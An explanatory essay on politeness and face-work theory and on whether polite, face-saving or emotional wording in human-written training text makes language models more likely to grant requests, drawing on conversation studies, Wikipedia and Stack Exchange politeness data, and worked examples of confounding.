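# How politeness and face-work in training text shape language model compliance

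## Politeness theory and the claim about training text

Politeness theory, a part of linguistics and sociology, explains why people word requests, refusals and criticisms as they do. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn from enormous amounts of text in which people make requests and others grant or refuse them. One claim is that this text teaches models to comply with polite requests.

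Take someone who wants a model to summarise a long contract. They might type any of these:

- Summarise this contract.
- You explained the last one so well. Shall we do this contract next?
- Sorry to ask for so much at once, but could you possibly summarise this contract?

The requests ask for the same thing and differ only in framing, which covers everything else in a request, including tone, reasons, claimed relationship and earlier turns of the conversation. Framing matters little when the request is to summarize a contract, since a model will probably do that anyway. It matters more where a model sometimes refuses. Adding "could you possibly" doesn't make a dangerous instruction safer, so courtesy alone should not change the request outcome, meaning whether the model grants the request, grants part of it or refuses. Some framing is more relevant, because a true statement that the asker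 is a nurse can change what a sensible answer is. Whether models do answer differently, and why, are empirical questions.

### Face and face-work

Politeness theory takes its central term, "face", from sociology. Goffman (1967) observes in *Interaction Ritual* that everyone in an encounter takes a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that conveys how they see the situation and the people in it, including themselves. Face is the positive social value a person claims through that line. This public self-image depends on other people's support, which they usually give. Participants accept each other's lines for the duration of the talk, often without believing them, and Goffman calls this a "working" acceptance as opposed to a real one.

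Face-work is what people do to keep their actions consistent with face, their own and everyone else's. They often do this by avoiding threats to face. They steer away from awkward topics, send go-betweens, explain beforehand why nobody should take offence, or reply vaguely enough to spare the listener's feelings, even though the reply may not help the listener. When avoidance fails, correction follows, and Goffman divides it into four moves: someone challenges the offence, the offender offers an apology or excuse, the injured party accepts, and the offender gives thanks. An exchange as short as "Excuse me" and "Certainly" can cover most of these moves.

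One of Goffman's footnotes describes something close to the claim about models. He writes that street salesmen know a reluctant customer may buy simply to save them from losing face. Goffman gives no figures, so the example illustrates a mechanism without showing how often it works.

### Five ways to ask

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) turned Goffman's idea of face into a theory of how people choose their words. They distinguished positive face, the wish to be approved of, from negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. A face-threatening act runs against either wish. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because, if it succeeds, it obliges the hearer to do something. Refusing is also face-threatening, because it signals that the hearer does not share the asker's want or does not care enough to act on it, which threatens the asker's positive face.

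A speaker who wants something can deal with the threat to face in five ways, and the table shows all five for two requests. The money request comes from eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a teaching page in which a person at a bus stop finds that they have no cash. The dishes examples come from Dimitrova-Galaczi's review of the field, *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, except for the last, which was added to complete the set.

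| Strategy | Money for the bus | The dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bald: ask outright | "Give me some money!" | "Wash the dishes." |
| Positive politeness: show liking or shared membership | "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." | "How about washing the dishes for us?" |
| Negative politeness: play down the imposition | An apology, then "could I possibly borrow some money" | "Could you do the dishes?" |
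| Off record: hint | "Oh no, I'm out of cash" | "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." |
| Not asking | Walk home | Wash them yourself |

The order runs from the greatest threat to the hearer's face to the least. Positive politeness ranks as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. A hint is safer still because the speaker can deny having asked, and the hearer can offer help rather than comply with a request. But the hearer may miss the hint or pretend to.

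Which strategy a speaker picks depends on the weight of the act, and Brown and Levinson give a formula for it:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as their culture ranks it. The heavier the act, the further down the table a speaker should go.

Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* gives a scale of impositions, from borrowing a pen for a minute, to a book for a week, to a car for even a short time. The scores below run from 1 to 5 for each term. The theory doesn't specify units, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

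| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate's pen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A classmate's car | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| A professor's pen | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

A student can ask a classmate for a pen by saying "Lend me your pen," but asking to borrow the classmate's car calls for an apology, a reason and a way for the classmate to refuse. The formula gives asking a professor for a pen the same weight as asking the classmate for a car, even though a pen is a trivial thing to lend, because it adds its three terms and lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. This is a strong assumption, since plenty of people would ask a professor for a pen with a quick "could I borrow that?" and still hesitate to ask a classmate for a car.

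If the formula is right, people are most polite when they ask for a lot or ask someone powerful, which is also when they are most likely to be refused. A raw count of human requests could therefore show polite ones failing more often, even if politeness helped every one of them. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the weight, a study has to compare requests for similar things between people in similar positions.

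### The objection from Japanese

Brown and Levinson presented positive and negative face as universal. The best-known objection comes from Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, two linguists who work on Japanese. Matsumoto argued that Japanese speakers care above all about their place in a group, and that the wish to keep one's own territory free of imposition is foreign to them. Her simplest example is the sentence "today is Saturday". In Japanese, the speaker has to choose a casual, formal or very formal verb ending according to who is listening, even though the sentence asks for nothing and threatens nobody. Ide argued more generally that Brown and Levinson describe volition, in which a speaker chooses polite wording to get something done, whereas much of Japanese politeness is discernment (*wakimae*), in which the speaker follows the form that rank and setting prescribe.

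Matsumoto's other main example is the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, roughly "please treat me favourably", which people say when they meet. She reads it as a direct request and therefore an imposition, yet it is very polite. If imposing on someone can show deference, then deference cannot be a matter of playing down impositions.

Pizziconi replies in detail in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* by analysing the greeting's verb and adverb. The verb is in a humble form that speakers reserve for acts that benefit the hearer or at least do no harm. A student can use that form to offer a teacher a list of the class's e-mail addresses, but "shall I write an essay for you?" sounds wrong in it, even though the teacher's rank is the same. The adverb *doozo* is used with offers and invitations. Adding it before "open the window" means the hearer may open the window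 if they like, whereas adding *sumimasen* ("excuse me") makes the sentence a request. On this reading, the greeting is positive politeness because it honours the hearer as someone with favours to give and imposes nothing. Pizziconi also cites work showing that Japanese speakers soften their judgements by talking as if the matter lay outside their own territory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that territory means nothing to them.

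This defense works better for the two kinds of face than for the rest of the theory. "Today is Saturday" remains a problem. Some defenders answer that a superior's rank raises P and so raises W, but Pizziconi points out that they never explain why the sentence should count as a threat at all. She also grants that Brown and Levinson overemphasized calculation and underemphasized fixed norms, and that what counts as losing face may differ between cultures. Several researchers in Dimitrova-Galaczi's review conclude that languages lie on a continuum, with both obligatory and chosen politeness in different proportions.

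The dispute matters for training text because a relation between courtesy and compliance in English may not hold in Japanese. Where grammar requires a polite ending on nearly every sentence, the ending mostly reflects rank and setting, and it may be a poor predictor of whether a request will succeed.

### Markers, face-work and sentiment

Politeness markers, face-work and sentiment can vary separately, though people who write about polite prompts often conflate them. A politeness marker is a word or phrase such as "please" or "sorry to bother you". Face-work is what a speaker does to manage face, with or without such markers. Sentiment is expressed feeling, such as grief, panic, affection or gratitude.

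Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, insist that a face threat depends on what a speaker intends and cannot be identified from the words. They give two questions from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages, neither of which contains "please". In one, an editor greets a colleague by name and asks if there is any reason for a category's odd name. In the other, an editor answers a question by asking why anyone would request a second review three days after the first one failed. Both questions impose because they demand an answer, but the second also challenges the other editor, so it comes across as ruder.

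Compliments show how much the classification can vary. An earlier set of annotations, which Soubki and colleagues used as a template, counts a compliment as a friendly act that builds agreement. Soubki and colleagues follow Brown and Levinson and count it as an imposition, because the speaker presumes that the hearer wants their praise. Two studies that cite the same theory could therefore classify a prompt that opens by flattering a model in opposite ways.

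Dimitrova-Galaczi blames much of the field's confusion on a failure to separate everyday politeness, meaning good manners, from politeness as a technical concept. When researchers ask volunteers to rate how polite requests are, the volunteers apply the everyday sense. Their scores reflect how polite each request seemed, and two requests with the same score may use quite different strategies.

Sentiment is also distinct from politeness. Either can occur without the other, as in a tearful plea with no courteous words or a courteous bank letter with no feeling in it. But Goffman holds that emotions work as moves in the ritual of face-work, and suggests that a child who cries after a refusal is making such a move rather than merely venting frustration. An appeal made in distress may succeed because it shows a real need, which is a reason to help, or because refusing would look heartless, which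 puts pressure on the refuser's face, and a single pleading sentence can do both.

Experiments on polite wording are difficult because turning a rude prompt into a polite one usually also makes it longer and adds a reason and an apology. To attribute a difference in compliance to any single feature, the experimenter needs a matched control, a prompt that differs from the test prompt only in that feature.

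### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust these numbers to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next piece of text in a very large corpus of web pages, books, forum threads and other writing. More exactly, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label a sentence as a polite request or a reply as a refusal. The result is a base model, which will write a plausible second half of a forum thread when given the first.

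Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the corpus grant 60 in 100 courteous requests for some favour and 40 in 100 blunt requests for the same favour. A base model that had learned this pattern would give a probability of about 0.6 to a reply granting the courteous request and 0.4 to one granting the blunt request, even if the model had no face to lose and could not be flattered. The courteous requests might have succeeded only because those askers already knew the people they were asking. If the text didn't show that they knew each other, the model would still use the courtesy to predict the reply. Wording could therefore affect a model's predictions more than it ever affected the people who wrote the text.

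Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, ratings that compare answers, and written rules. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing with a list of similar questions. It also learns to decline certain requests, from examples and ratings that favour declining. This training shifts the probabilities that pretraining set rather than giving the model a table of banned subjects to look up, though some products add separate filters that work more like such a table. Because the model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including its courtesies, framing could affect whether the model refuses.

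Researchers usually report the compliance rate (the share of replies that deliver what the prompt asked for) and the refusal rate (the share that decline). The two need not add up to 100%, because some studies have a middle category for partial or evasive answers. Neither a low nor a high refusal rate is good in itself, because a model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is known as over-refusal.

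### Four links

The claim that human text teaches models to give in to courtesy combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. *Wording predicts the outcome in human text.* Among requests for similar things, the courteous, face-saving or sentimental ones must do better than the rest. They need not do better because of their wording, since a model can learn from a correlation. But the correlation has to survive once one takes account of everything else a reader can see, above all the size of the favour.

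2. *The outcome is visible in the same text as the request.* A model cannot learn that a request succeeded if the page breaks off before the reply. Plenty of requests end that way. Someone passes the salt without a word, or the answer to a public post arrives in a private message. Refusals may also be hard to spot when they do appear. When Soubki and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences by their effect on face, it scored 0.73 out of 1 on impositions and 0.04 on assertions of the speaker's own freedom, the class that includes refusing a request. That measures one classifier on one kind of page, and a large model may do much better, but it is a warning to anyone who wants to count refusals in a corpus automatically.

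3. *The model learns the relation.* A pattern can sit in the corpus and still be too faint or too scattered for pretraining to pick up. The direct test uses a base model: give it the same request in two wordings and compare the probabilities of a granting reply. A finished assistant is a poor substitute, because post-training has already changed its replies.

4. *The relation survives post-training and moves refusals.* Developers train assistants to decline some requests however people phrase them, and that training could flatten whatever the base model had learned. The evidence needed here is a change in the refusal rate between matched prompts. A warmer tone or a longer answer would not be enough, since a model can decline very warmly.

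Most experiments on wording test finished assistants, so they can directly show that courtesy or distress changes how often a model refuses, but not whether the effect comes from pretraining text. Post-training could create a response to courtesy that the base model never had, since the people who write example conversations and rate answers have their own norms of politeness. A null result is just as ambiguous, because the pretraining text may contain no link between wording and compliance, or it may contain a strong one that post-training removed.

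## "Please" and small favours in recorded conversation

Many English-speaking parents teach their children that "please" is the magic word for getting a request granted. In *The Magic Word?*, Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2024) studied how people use it in everyday life, based on about 17 hours of video of British and American English speakers at meals, in kitchens, over board games and in a hair salon. Nearly everyone recorded was with people they knew.

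The researchers defined a request as any attempt to get another person to do a practical task, usually for the asker's benefit. This included orders, questions, statements of need, outstretched hands and repeats of failed requests, but not questions that sought only information. They coded each request for its grammar, whether it was minor or major, and whether the other person had already shown unwillingness. A minor request takes almost no time or effort, like passing the salt, while a major one takes time, money or other resources, like a lift from the airport.

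"Please" turned up in 69 of 1,060 attempts, or 7%:

- 35 (51%) came after the other person had already resisted.
- 23 (33%) interrupted someone who was busy with something else.
- 11 (16%) were awkward in some other way, as when a man who had just turned down a beer called out for one.

In one case of resistance, a mother wants her husband to sit at the dinner table. She asks twice without "please", and he stays in the kitchen. When he comes in, she asks again with "please", and he starts to sit but stops halfway. He sits down after she asks once more, again with "please". In a case of interruption, a man at the stove says "please" when he asks his wife to make up some stock. She is willing, and only has to add boiling water to a cup, but she is busy washing baby bottles. By contrast, someone who wants to borrow a friend's beanie first checks whether the friend plans to wear it, gets the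 go-ahead, and asks "Could I wear it?" without "please".

"Please" seems to cluster in requests that have already met resistance. Half of the polite requests followed resistance. In Kendrick's *Recruitment in English*, which draws partly on the same archive of recordings, only 44 of 211 requests between adults (21%) were repeat attempts, and some of those were repeated because nobody had heard. The comparison is rough, since people can also resist before the camera starts running.

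Brown and Levinson's formula for the weight of an act predicts more courtesy for bigger favours and for requests to strangers or superiors. In these recordings, "please" doesn't follow that pattern. It appeared in 6% of minor requests and 9% of major ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Children said it to adults about as often (10%) as adults said it to children (8%) or children said it to each other (6%). The recordings contain only 15 requests between strangers, one with "please", so the evidence on strangers is very thin. "Please" is also only one marker of politeness. Someone who wants a lift to the airport may acknowledge that it is a big favour by leading up to the request or phrasing it more tentatively. Chalfoun and colleagues suggest that speakers use such devices to handle other aspects of a request, so the formula may still hold for wording as a whole.

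The main text of *The Magic Word?* does not report how often people granted requests with "please", and its examples include both successes and failures. The wife made the stock and the husband sat down, but a 14-year-old who said "please" twice while asking for a dress did not get it. Neither the dinner-table exchange nor the dress request is good evidence about the word itself. The husband sat down after a polite request followed failed plain ones, but he may have given in simply because his wife kept asking. The mother had already turned down the dress on an earlier occasion, and answered that they had been through this before.

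### How small requests turn out

Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, report how often requests succeed, but not separately for requests with "please". They filmed or collected 41 hours of everyday life among speakers of eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa in Ecuador, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. The participants were adults who knew each other, and the study covered help they could give on the spot, such as passing a knife or flicking a light switch. Someone asked for such help, or visibly needed it, every 2 minutes and 17 seconds on average. The average was every 1.7 minutes when people were working on a task such as cooking, and every 7.7 minutes when they were just talking.

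Of 950 requests that met with help, a refusal or no reaction, people helped with 752 (79%), refused 90 (just under 10%) and ignored 108 (11%). Whether they were relatives made no detectable difference. Refusal rates did not differ detectably between languages, but Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than the others. The University of Sydney's summary, *Study shows human tendency to help others is universal*, reports that Murrinhpatha speakers helped with 64% of requests, ignored 26% and refused 10%. One member of the team speculates that ignoring a request lets people cope with constant demands for goods and services without having to turn anyone down.

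These rates describe how each episode ended, so a request that was refused at first but granted on the second attempt counts as help. When Kendrick counted every attempt in the English data separately, 62% succeeded, compared with 71% of final attempts. The lower figure is closer to what a language model would encounter in a transcript, where each attempt has its own reply. The outcomes were also hard to judge. In a test on some of the English cases, the coders agreed on the type of response only 66% of the time, and the team then recoded all the responses under a narrower instruction.

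People hardly ever explained why they were helping. When they refused, they usually gave a reason, and they seldom said "no":

| How people refused | Example | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason alone | "I'm busy" | 57 | 63% |
| "No" and a reason | "No, there's too little left" (composed for illustration) | 10 | 11% |
| "No" alone | "No" | 6 | 7% |
| Something else | "Get your own knife!" | 17 | 19% |

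Of the 90 refusals, 74% came with a reason and only 18% contained "no" or its equivalent. Rossi and colleagues take this as a sign that people everywhere treat small-scale help as the default and refusal as a departure that needs justification. Anyone counting refusals by searching the corpus for "no" would have found only 16 of them. A model that learned from such talk would learn to associate refusing with giving reasons, which could affect how assistants word their own refusals.

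### Why polite requests can fail more often

In the recordings, people tend to say "please" when they have already met resistance or are about to interrupt. This is a second reason, besides the size of the favour, why a raw count could show polite requests failing more often.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow using the size of the favour as an example. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 plain requests, mostly for small favours, and 1,000 polite requests, mostly for large ones.

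| | Plain requests granted | Polite requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Small favours | 855 of 900 (95%) | 97 of 100 (97%) |
| Large favours | 30 of 100 (30%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All favours | 885 of 1,000 (88.5%) | 457 of 1,000 (45.7%) |

Politeness helps with small favours, by 2 percentage points, and with large ones, by 10. Yet in the bottom row polite requests do far worse. Each overall rate is an average weighted by the mix of favours:

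- Plain: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%
- Polite: 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.7%

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The size of the favour is a confounder because it affects both how people ask and what answer they get. One way to remove its influence is to compare plain and polite requests with the same mix of small and large favours. If half the favours were small and half large, plain requests would succeed 62.5% of the time and polite ones 68.5%, a difference of 6 percentage points.

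Suppose a learner has to predict whether each request will succeed. If it is given the size of the favour, it will raise its estimate slightly for polite wording. If it is given only the wording, it should lower its estimate from 88.5% to 45.7% when the wording is polite, because a polite request is probably for something large. The lower estimate will be right on average as long as people keep asking in the same way.

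A learner without information about the size of a favour makes wrong predictions when someone changes the wording on purpose. Suppose someone who was going to ask for a small favour plainly adds "please" as an experiment. The true chance of success rises from 95% to 97%, but the learner predicts a fall of more than 40 points. People who try out courteous prompts on language models make this kind of change.

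A language model can often infer the size of a favour from the request itself, as with "pass the salt" and "lend me your car". But in the recordings that Chalfoun and colleagues studied, "please" was associated with earlier resistance or interruption, and its link with size was too weak to detect. The same arithmetic applies if the rows of the table are "no resistance so far" and "already resisted", but earlier resistance is harder to identify from the text. A transcript of the family dinner would include the husband's earlier failures to sit down. With the dress, the only sign of an earlier refusal comes in the mother's reply. A model predicting that reply would have little evidence besides the daughter's wording, so it would be reasonable for it to treat her "please" as a hint of resistance. The association a model learns between "please" and compliance could therefore depend on how much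 of the earlier interaction its training text includes.

Experiments with matched controls avoid this problem. In one, *Say please*, eight trained callers made a request of 304 American undergraduates, sometimes with "please" and sometimes without. More students complied when the callers left the word out (χ² = 6.43, p < 0.05). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, which is small but opposite to the experimenters' prediction.

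*Please and no, thank you* (2022) covers a larger set of 12 experiments. Adding a polite word to a request did not significantly change compliance, with an estimated effect of 0.11 standard deviations in favour of politeness. The wording of the reply mattered more. People were quicker to decline if they could say "No, thank you" rather than just "No", an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. These results suggest that people often comply because refusing feels rude, and that an easy way to refuse politely relieves some of that pressure.

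The experiments give little reason to think that "please" alone persuades many people. The gains in the invented table are probably too large for that one word, though a fuller apology or a good reason might do more. "Please" may even backfire. In UCLA's account of the research, *Study finds saying 'please' may not be so polite in everyday requests* (2024), Chalfoun warns that in the wrong setting it can sound pushy, or as if the speaker doubts the other person's willingness to help. That fits the recordings. If people mostly hear "please" after they have shown reluctance, then hearing it at the outset may suggest that the speaker expects reluctance.

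### What transcripts leave out

Video usually shows which requests succeeded, but a transcript of the words alone can leave out the outcome. Rossi and colleagues found that in most of the eight languages, people mostly helped without speaking. Refusals almost always included words (73 of the 75 that the team could classify this way).

Kendrick describes a case in which even the request is silent. A woman finishes her cheesecake and holds out the empty bowl. A man standing by the sink takes it and puts it in, while he goes on talking about what might go with meringue. A transcript of the words alone would show a conversation about food and no favour. Wholly silent requests make up only 8% of Kendrick's English cases, but about 35% of the responses had no words. English speakers are also among the more talkative helpers in the eight-language comparison.

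People also rarely say "thank you" after a request is granted. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, looked at 928 successful requests in the same eight languages and found thanks or approval after only 51 of them (5.5%), counting nods and remarks such as "sweet". English had the highest rate, 14.5%, and Cha'palaa speakers offered no thanks in 96 cases.

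This could distort a count. The data from the eight languages include 752 cases of help and 90 refusals. Most help was silent, so assume that people spoke in 40% of the cases where they helped. A transcript would then contain about 301 spoken acceptances and 88 spoken refusals. Refusals would make up 23% of the visible outcomes, when the true figure is 11%. Ignored requests would add to the confusion, since in a bare transcript they can look the same as requests that were silently granted.

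Silence is probably more common after some kinds of request than others, so it may distort the comparison between polite and blunt wording as well as make people look less helpful. Rossi and colleagues note that "Can you bring me a knife?" invites a "yes" or "sure" before the knife arrives, whereas "Bring me a knife" only calls for the knife. They offer this as one reason why English and Italian speakers, who often phrase requests as questions, also tend to answer aloud. In the English data, Kendrick found that 69% of requests phrased as questions got a spoken response, compared with 52% of those phrased as statements.

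That difference could make politeness appear to be rewarded when it isn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people phrase 100 requests as questions and 100 as orders, and that 90 of each succeed. Everyone who refuses says so, but helpers say "sure" or something similar after 70% of the successful questions and only 20% of the successful orders.

| | Spoken acceptances | Spoken refusals | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
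|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 63 | 10 | 86% | 90% |
| Orders | 18 | 10 | 64% | 90% |

Someone who read only the words would conclude that asking politely raises the chance of success by 22 points, although the form of the request made no difference. The earlier table showed the opposite error, in which polite requests looked less effective than they were. Both errors could occur in a real corpus, and they would not necessarily cancel out.

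A good reader can infer some of the missing outcomes. If someone asks for the salt and the conversation moves on, they probably got it, and a model might learn to make that inference too. Text from other sources has different gaps. A novelist can write that someone passed the salt, and when a person asks a question on a forum, the answer is itself the favour. The distortion should be worst in bare transcripts and subtitles, which are only part of models' training text. The recordings also don't show how people use "please" in writing, because Chalfoun and colleagues studied only face-to-face requests, mostly between people who could see whether the other person was busy.

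## Polite requests on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

On Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, people who have mostly never met ask each other for things in writing. Wikipedia's volunteer editors leave requests on "talk pages", where they discuss articles and each other's work. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The largest, Stack Overflow, is for programmers.

Both also supply training text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, documented a large collection of openly licensed text and the mixture they drew from it to train two language models. Three of its sources contain many requests:

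| Source | Contents | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Questions with their answers and comments | 13.5% |
| Wikimedia | Articles and talk pages from Wikipedia and its sister projects | 8.6% |
| GitHub | Comment threads about software problems and proposed changes | 6.1% |

Together they make up 28% of the mixture. Their share is probably smaller in ordinary corpora, which also include the much larger part of the web that has no open licence. The Wikimedia figure also doesn't separate talk pages from articles, and talk pages may be rare in other corpora. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) found a standard, ready-to-use dataset of Wikipedia articles but only one-off datasets of talk pages. Kandpal and colleagues ran a toxicity filter over the GitHub threads but not over the other two sources, so some of the rudest GitHub exchanges may be missing.

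### Scoring politeness

The best-known data on polite requests come from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected about 409,000 requests from the two sites and had people rate the politeness of 10,957 of them. Researchers usually call this collection the Stanford politeness corpus. The Wikipedia requests come from editors' personal talk pages, and the Stack Exchange requests are comments asking a poster for more detail or a correction, rather than the questions that open a page. Each rated request has two sentences, the second ending in a question mark, so the corpus contains few plain orders.

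Five raters, all living in the United States, judged each request. They imagined that it had come from a co-worker by email and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Some raters are more generous than others, so the researchers put everyone on a common scale:

z = (rating − rater's average rating) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose the slider runs from 0 to 100. One rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20 and gives a request 80. Another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10 and gives it 50. Both ratings become a z value of +1, because each is one standard deviation above that rater's average. A request's politeness score is the average of its five z values. Across all requests, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

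The scores are more reliable at the extremes. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the Wikipedia requests in the rudest quarter and 51% in the politest quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters.

The next table gives the average politeness score of Wikipedia requests containing each marker, and the share of those requests that were in the politest quarter. A marker unrelated to politeness would have an average score of 0 and a share of 25%.

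| Marker | Example | Average score | In politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | 0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you", "Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you", "Will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
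| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

"Please" is polite in the middle of a sentence but slightly rude at the start. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest this is because mid-sentence "please" usually accompanies an indirect request such as "could you", while an opening "please" tends to introduce an order and can seem insincere.

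These are average scores for whole requests, so they don't measure what each marker adds. "Could you please say more" counts towards both "please" and "could", and someone who writes it may well have thanked the reader in the sentence before. Adding "please" to an otherwise unchanged prompt won't necessarily raise its score by 0.49.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the politest quarter of requests from the rudest quarter. On Wikipedia, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87% for a new set of human raters. When they trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, accuracy fell to 68%. Other researchers have since applied the classifier or its markers to other text, including requests for free pizza.

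### Politeness and status

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used the classifier to score all the requests in their data and compare groups of people. Wikipedia's editors elect administrators, who can block other editors and delete articles. Of the requests that future administrators wrote before their election, 30% were in the politest quarter, compared with 22% for candidates who lost and 25% for editors who were not administrators. After the election, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite.

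Stack Overflow shows a similar pattern. When the person who asked the original question made a request in the comments, it was in the politest quarter of requests 32% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. Among question-askers, the share was 27% for users with low reputation and 23% for those with high reputation. These results fit Brown and Levinson's formula, in which a request weighs more when the hearer has more power over the speaker.

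These comparisons relate the wording of requests to the asker's status, but none measures whether anyone granted the requests. Like the size of the favour, status could confound a link between politeness and compliance, since people may comply with administrators because of their powers.

The election result suggests that courtesy goes with a reward, since the politer candidates won, but voters may have been responding to other qualities that polite editors tend to have, such as patience. The reward is also hard to find in the text, because the courteous request is on a colleague's talk page and the vote is on a different page, at least a month later for the requests in this comparison. A model would have to connect the two to learn that polite editors win elections, and it still would not have learned that people do what polite editors ask.

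### Requests that impose politely

In a 2024 study of Wikipedia, Soubki and colleagues treated a face threat as a matter of intention and measured how closely it coincides with perceived politeness. They distinguished eight face acts, according to whether an act threatens or supports the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer. Two of the researchers hand-labelled 1,850 sentences from talk pages, and the team used these to train a model that labelled about 1.3 million more. They then compared the labels with automatic politeness scores.

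A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. These are the correlations for three of the acts:

| Face act | Typical uses | With politeness | With impoliteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition on the hearer | Requests, commands, questions | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Disagreement | Criticism, insults | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| Indebtedness | Thanks, accepting an offer | 0.31 | −0.25 |

Whether a sentence imposes on someone is almost uncorrelated with whether it comes across as polite. The politeness scores apply to whole posts and the face acts to single sentences, which weakens all the correlations. But indebtedness still reached 0.31, so this mismatch probably isn't the only reason the correlation for impositions is so close to zero.

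The two measures also diverge when Soubki and colleagues compare groups of editors. Editors who are not administrators impose more often than administrators do, but their impositions come across as polite 3 percentage points more often. Administrators express more agreement, but their agreement is polite 4 percentage points less often. Soubki and colleagues caution that most of their effects are small.

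Testing whether polite requests in a corpus succeed more often requires at least three labels for each exchange: whether someone made a request, how polite it sounded, and what happened next. The Stanford corpus has the first two labels but not the third.

### Replies in discussion groups

In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Burke and Kraut (2008) examined how the politeness of a message related to the number of replies it received. They took 576 thread-opening messages from 12 online discussion groups, and an average of 14 people rated the politeness of each message. They then estimated how many replies a polite and a rude message of average length would receive in each group. The table shows the estimates for eight of the groups.

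| Group | Replies to a rude message | Replies to a polite message |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Life extension | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Quilting | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| C programming | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Electronics design | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| Economics | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| Atheism | 2.90 | 0.75 |

Polite messages drew significantly more replies in five of the 12 groups and significantly fewer in another five. The other two showed no clear difference. Even among technical subjects, politeness was associated with more replies about C but fewer about electronics.

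The reason may be that people post for different purposes. Burke and Kraut report that posters in the math group typically want help with a formula or a statistics package. In the atheism group, rude messages often start long arguments, and some come from trolls who post things like the lyrics of Christian children's songs. A rude message there gets nearly three replies, but the people replying aren't necessarily doing what its author wanted. A model trained on such threads could learn that rudeness gets angry replies.

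The math result is the most relevant to requests, and it favours politeness by a factor of 13, though I would not put much weight on the size of the ratio.

The sample averages only 48 messages per group, and math was the politest group, so the estimate for rude math messages is probably based on very few examples.

On Stack Exchange, politeness also affects which answers askers choose. UT Austin's *Civility Still Matters to Some in Cyberspace* (2019) describes an analysis of more than 400,000 sets of questions and answers, in which askers preferred respectfully worded answers even when these were not the most useful. Politeness made no difference to other readers' votes. McCombs School of Business' *Don't Be Rude* adds that askers were more willing to accept a confrontational answer from someone with a high reputation.

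Stack Exchange displays the answer that the asker accepted ahead of the others, and Kandpal and colleagues kept this order in their training text. If askers favour polite answers, the first answer after a question will tend to be polite. A model trained on this text could learn to answer politely, whether or not the question was polite.

### The time taken to fix software issues

Software projects keep public lists of "issues", which are bug reports and requests for changes. Developers discuss each issue in comments until someone resolves it, so the time it takes to resolve an issue is a rough measure of how quickly a request succeeds.

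In *Software development* (2016), Destefanis and colleagues applied the Stanford classifier to 174,871 issues from 22 open-source projects. Every comment was polite in 5.3% of the issues and impolite in 56.9%, while 37.8% were mixed. The median fixing time was shortest for the all-polite issues, longer for the all-impolite ones, and longest for the mixed ones.

This order could arise even if politeness had no effect. An issue with one comment can't be mixed, and a long discussion is unlikely to be polite throughout. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of being polite, whatever the issue. With n comments, the chance that all are polite is 0.2ⁿ and the chance that all are impolite is 0.8ⁿ. The table applies this to 1,000 issues of each length.

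| Comments per issue | All polite | All impolite | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 640 | 320 |
| 5 | 0 | 328 | 672 |
| 10 | 0 | 107 | 893 |
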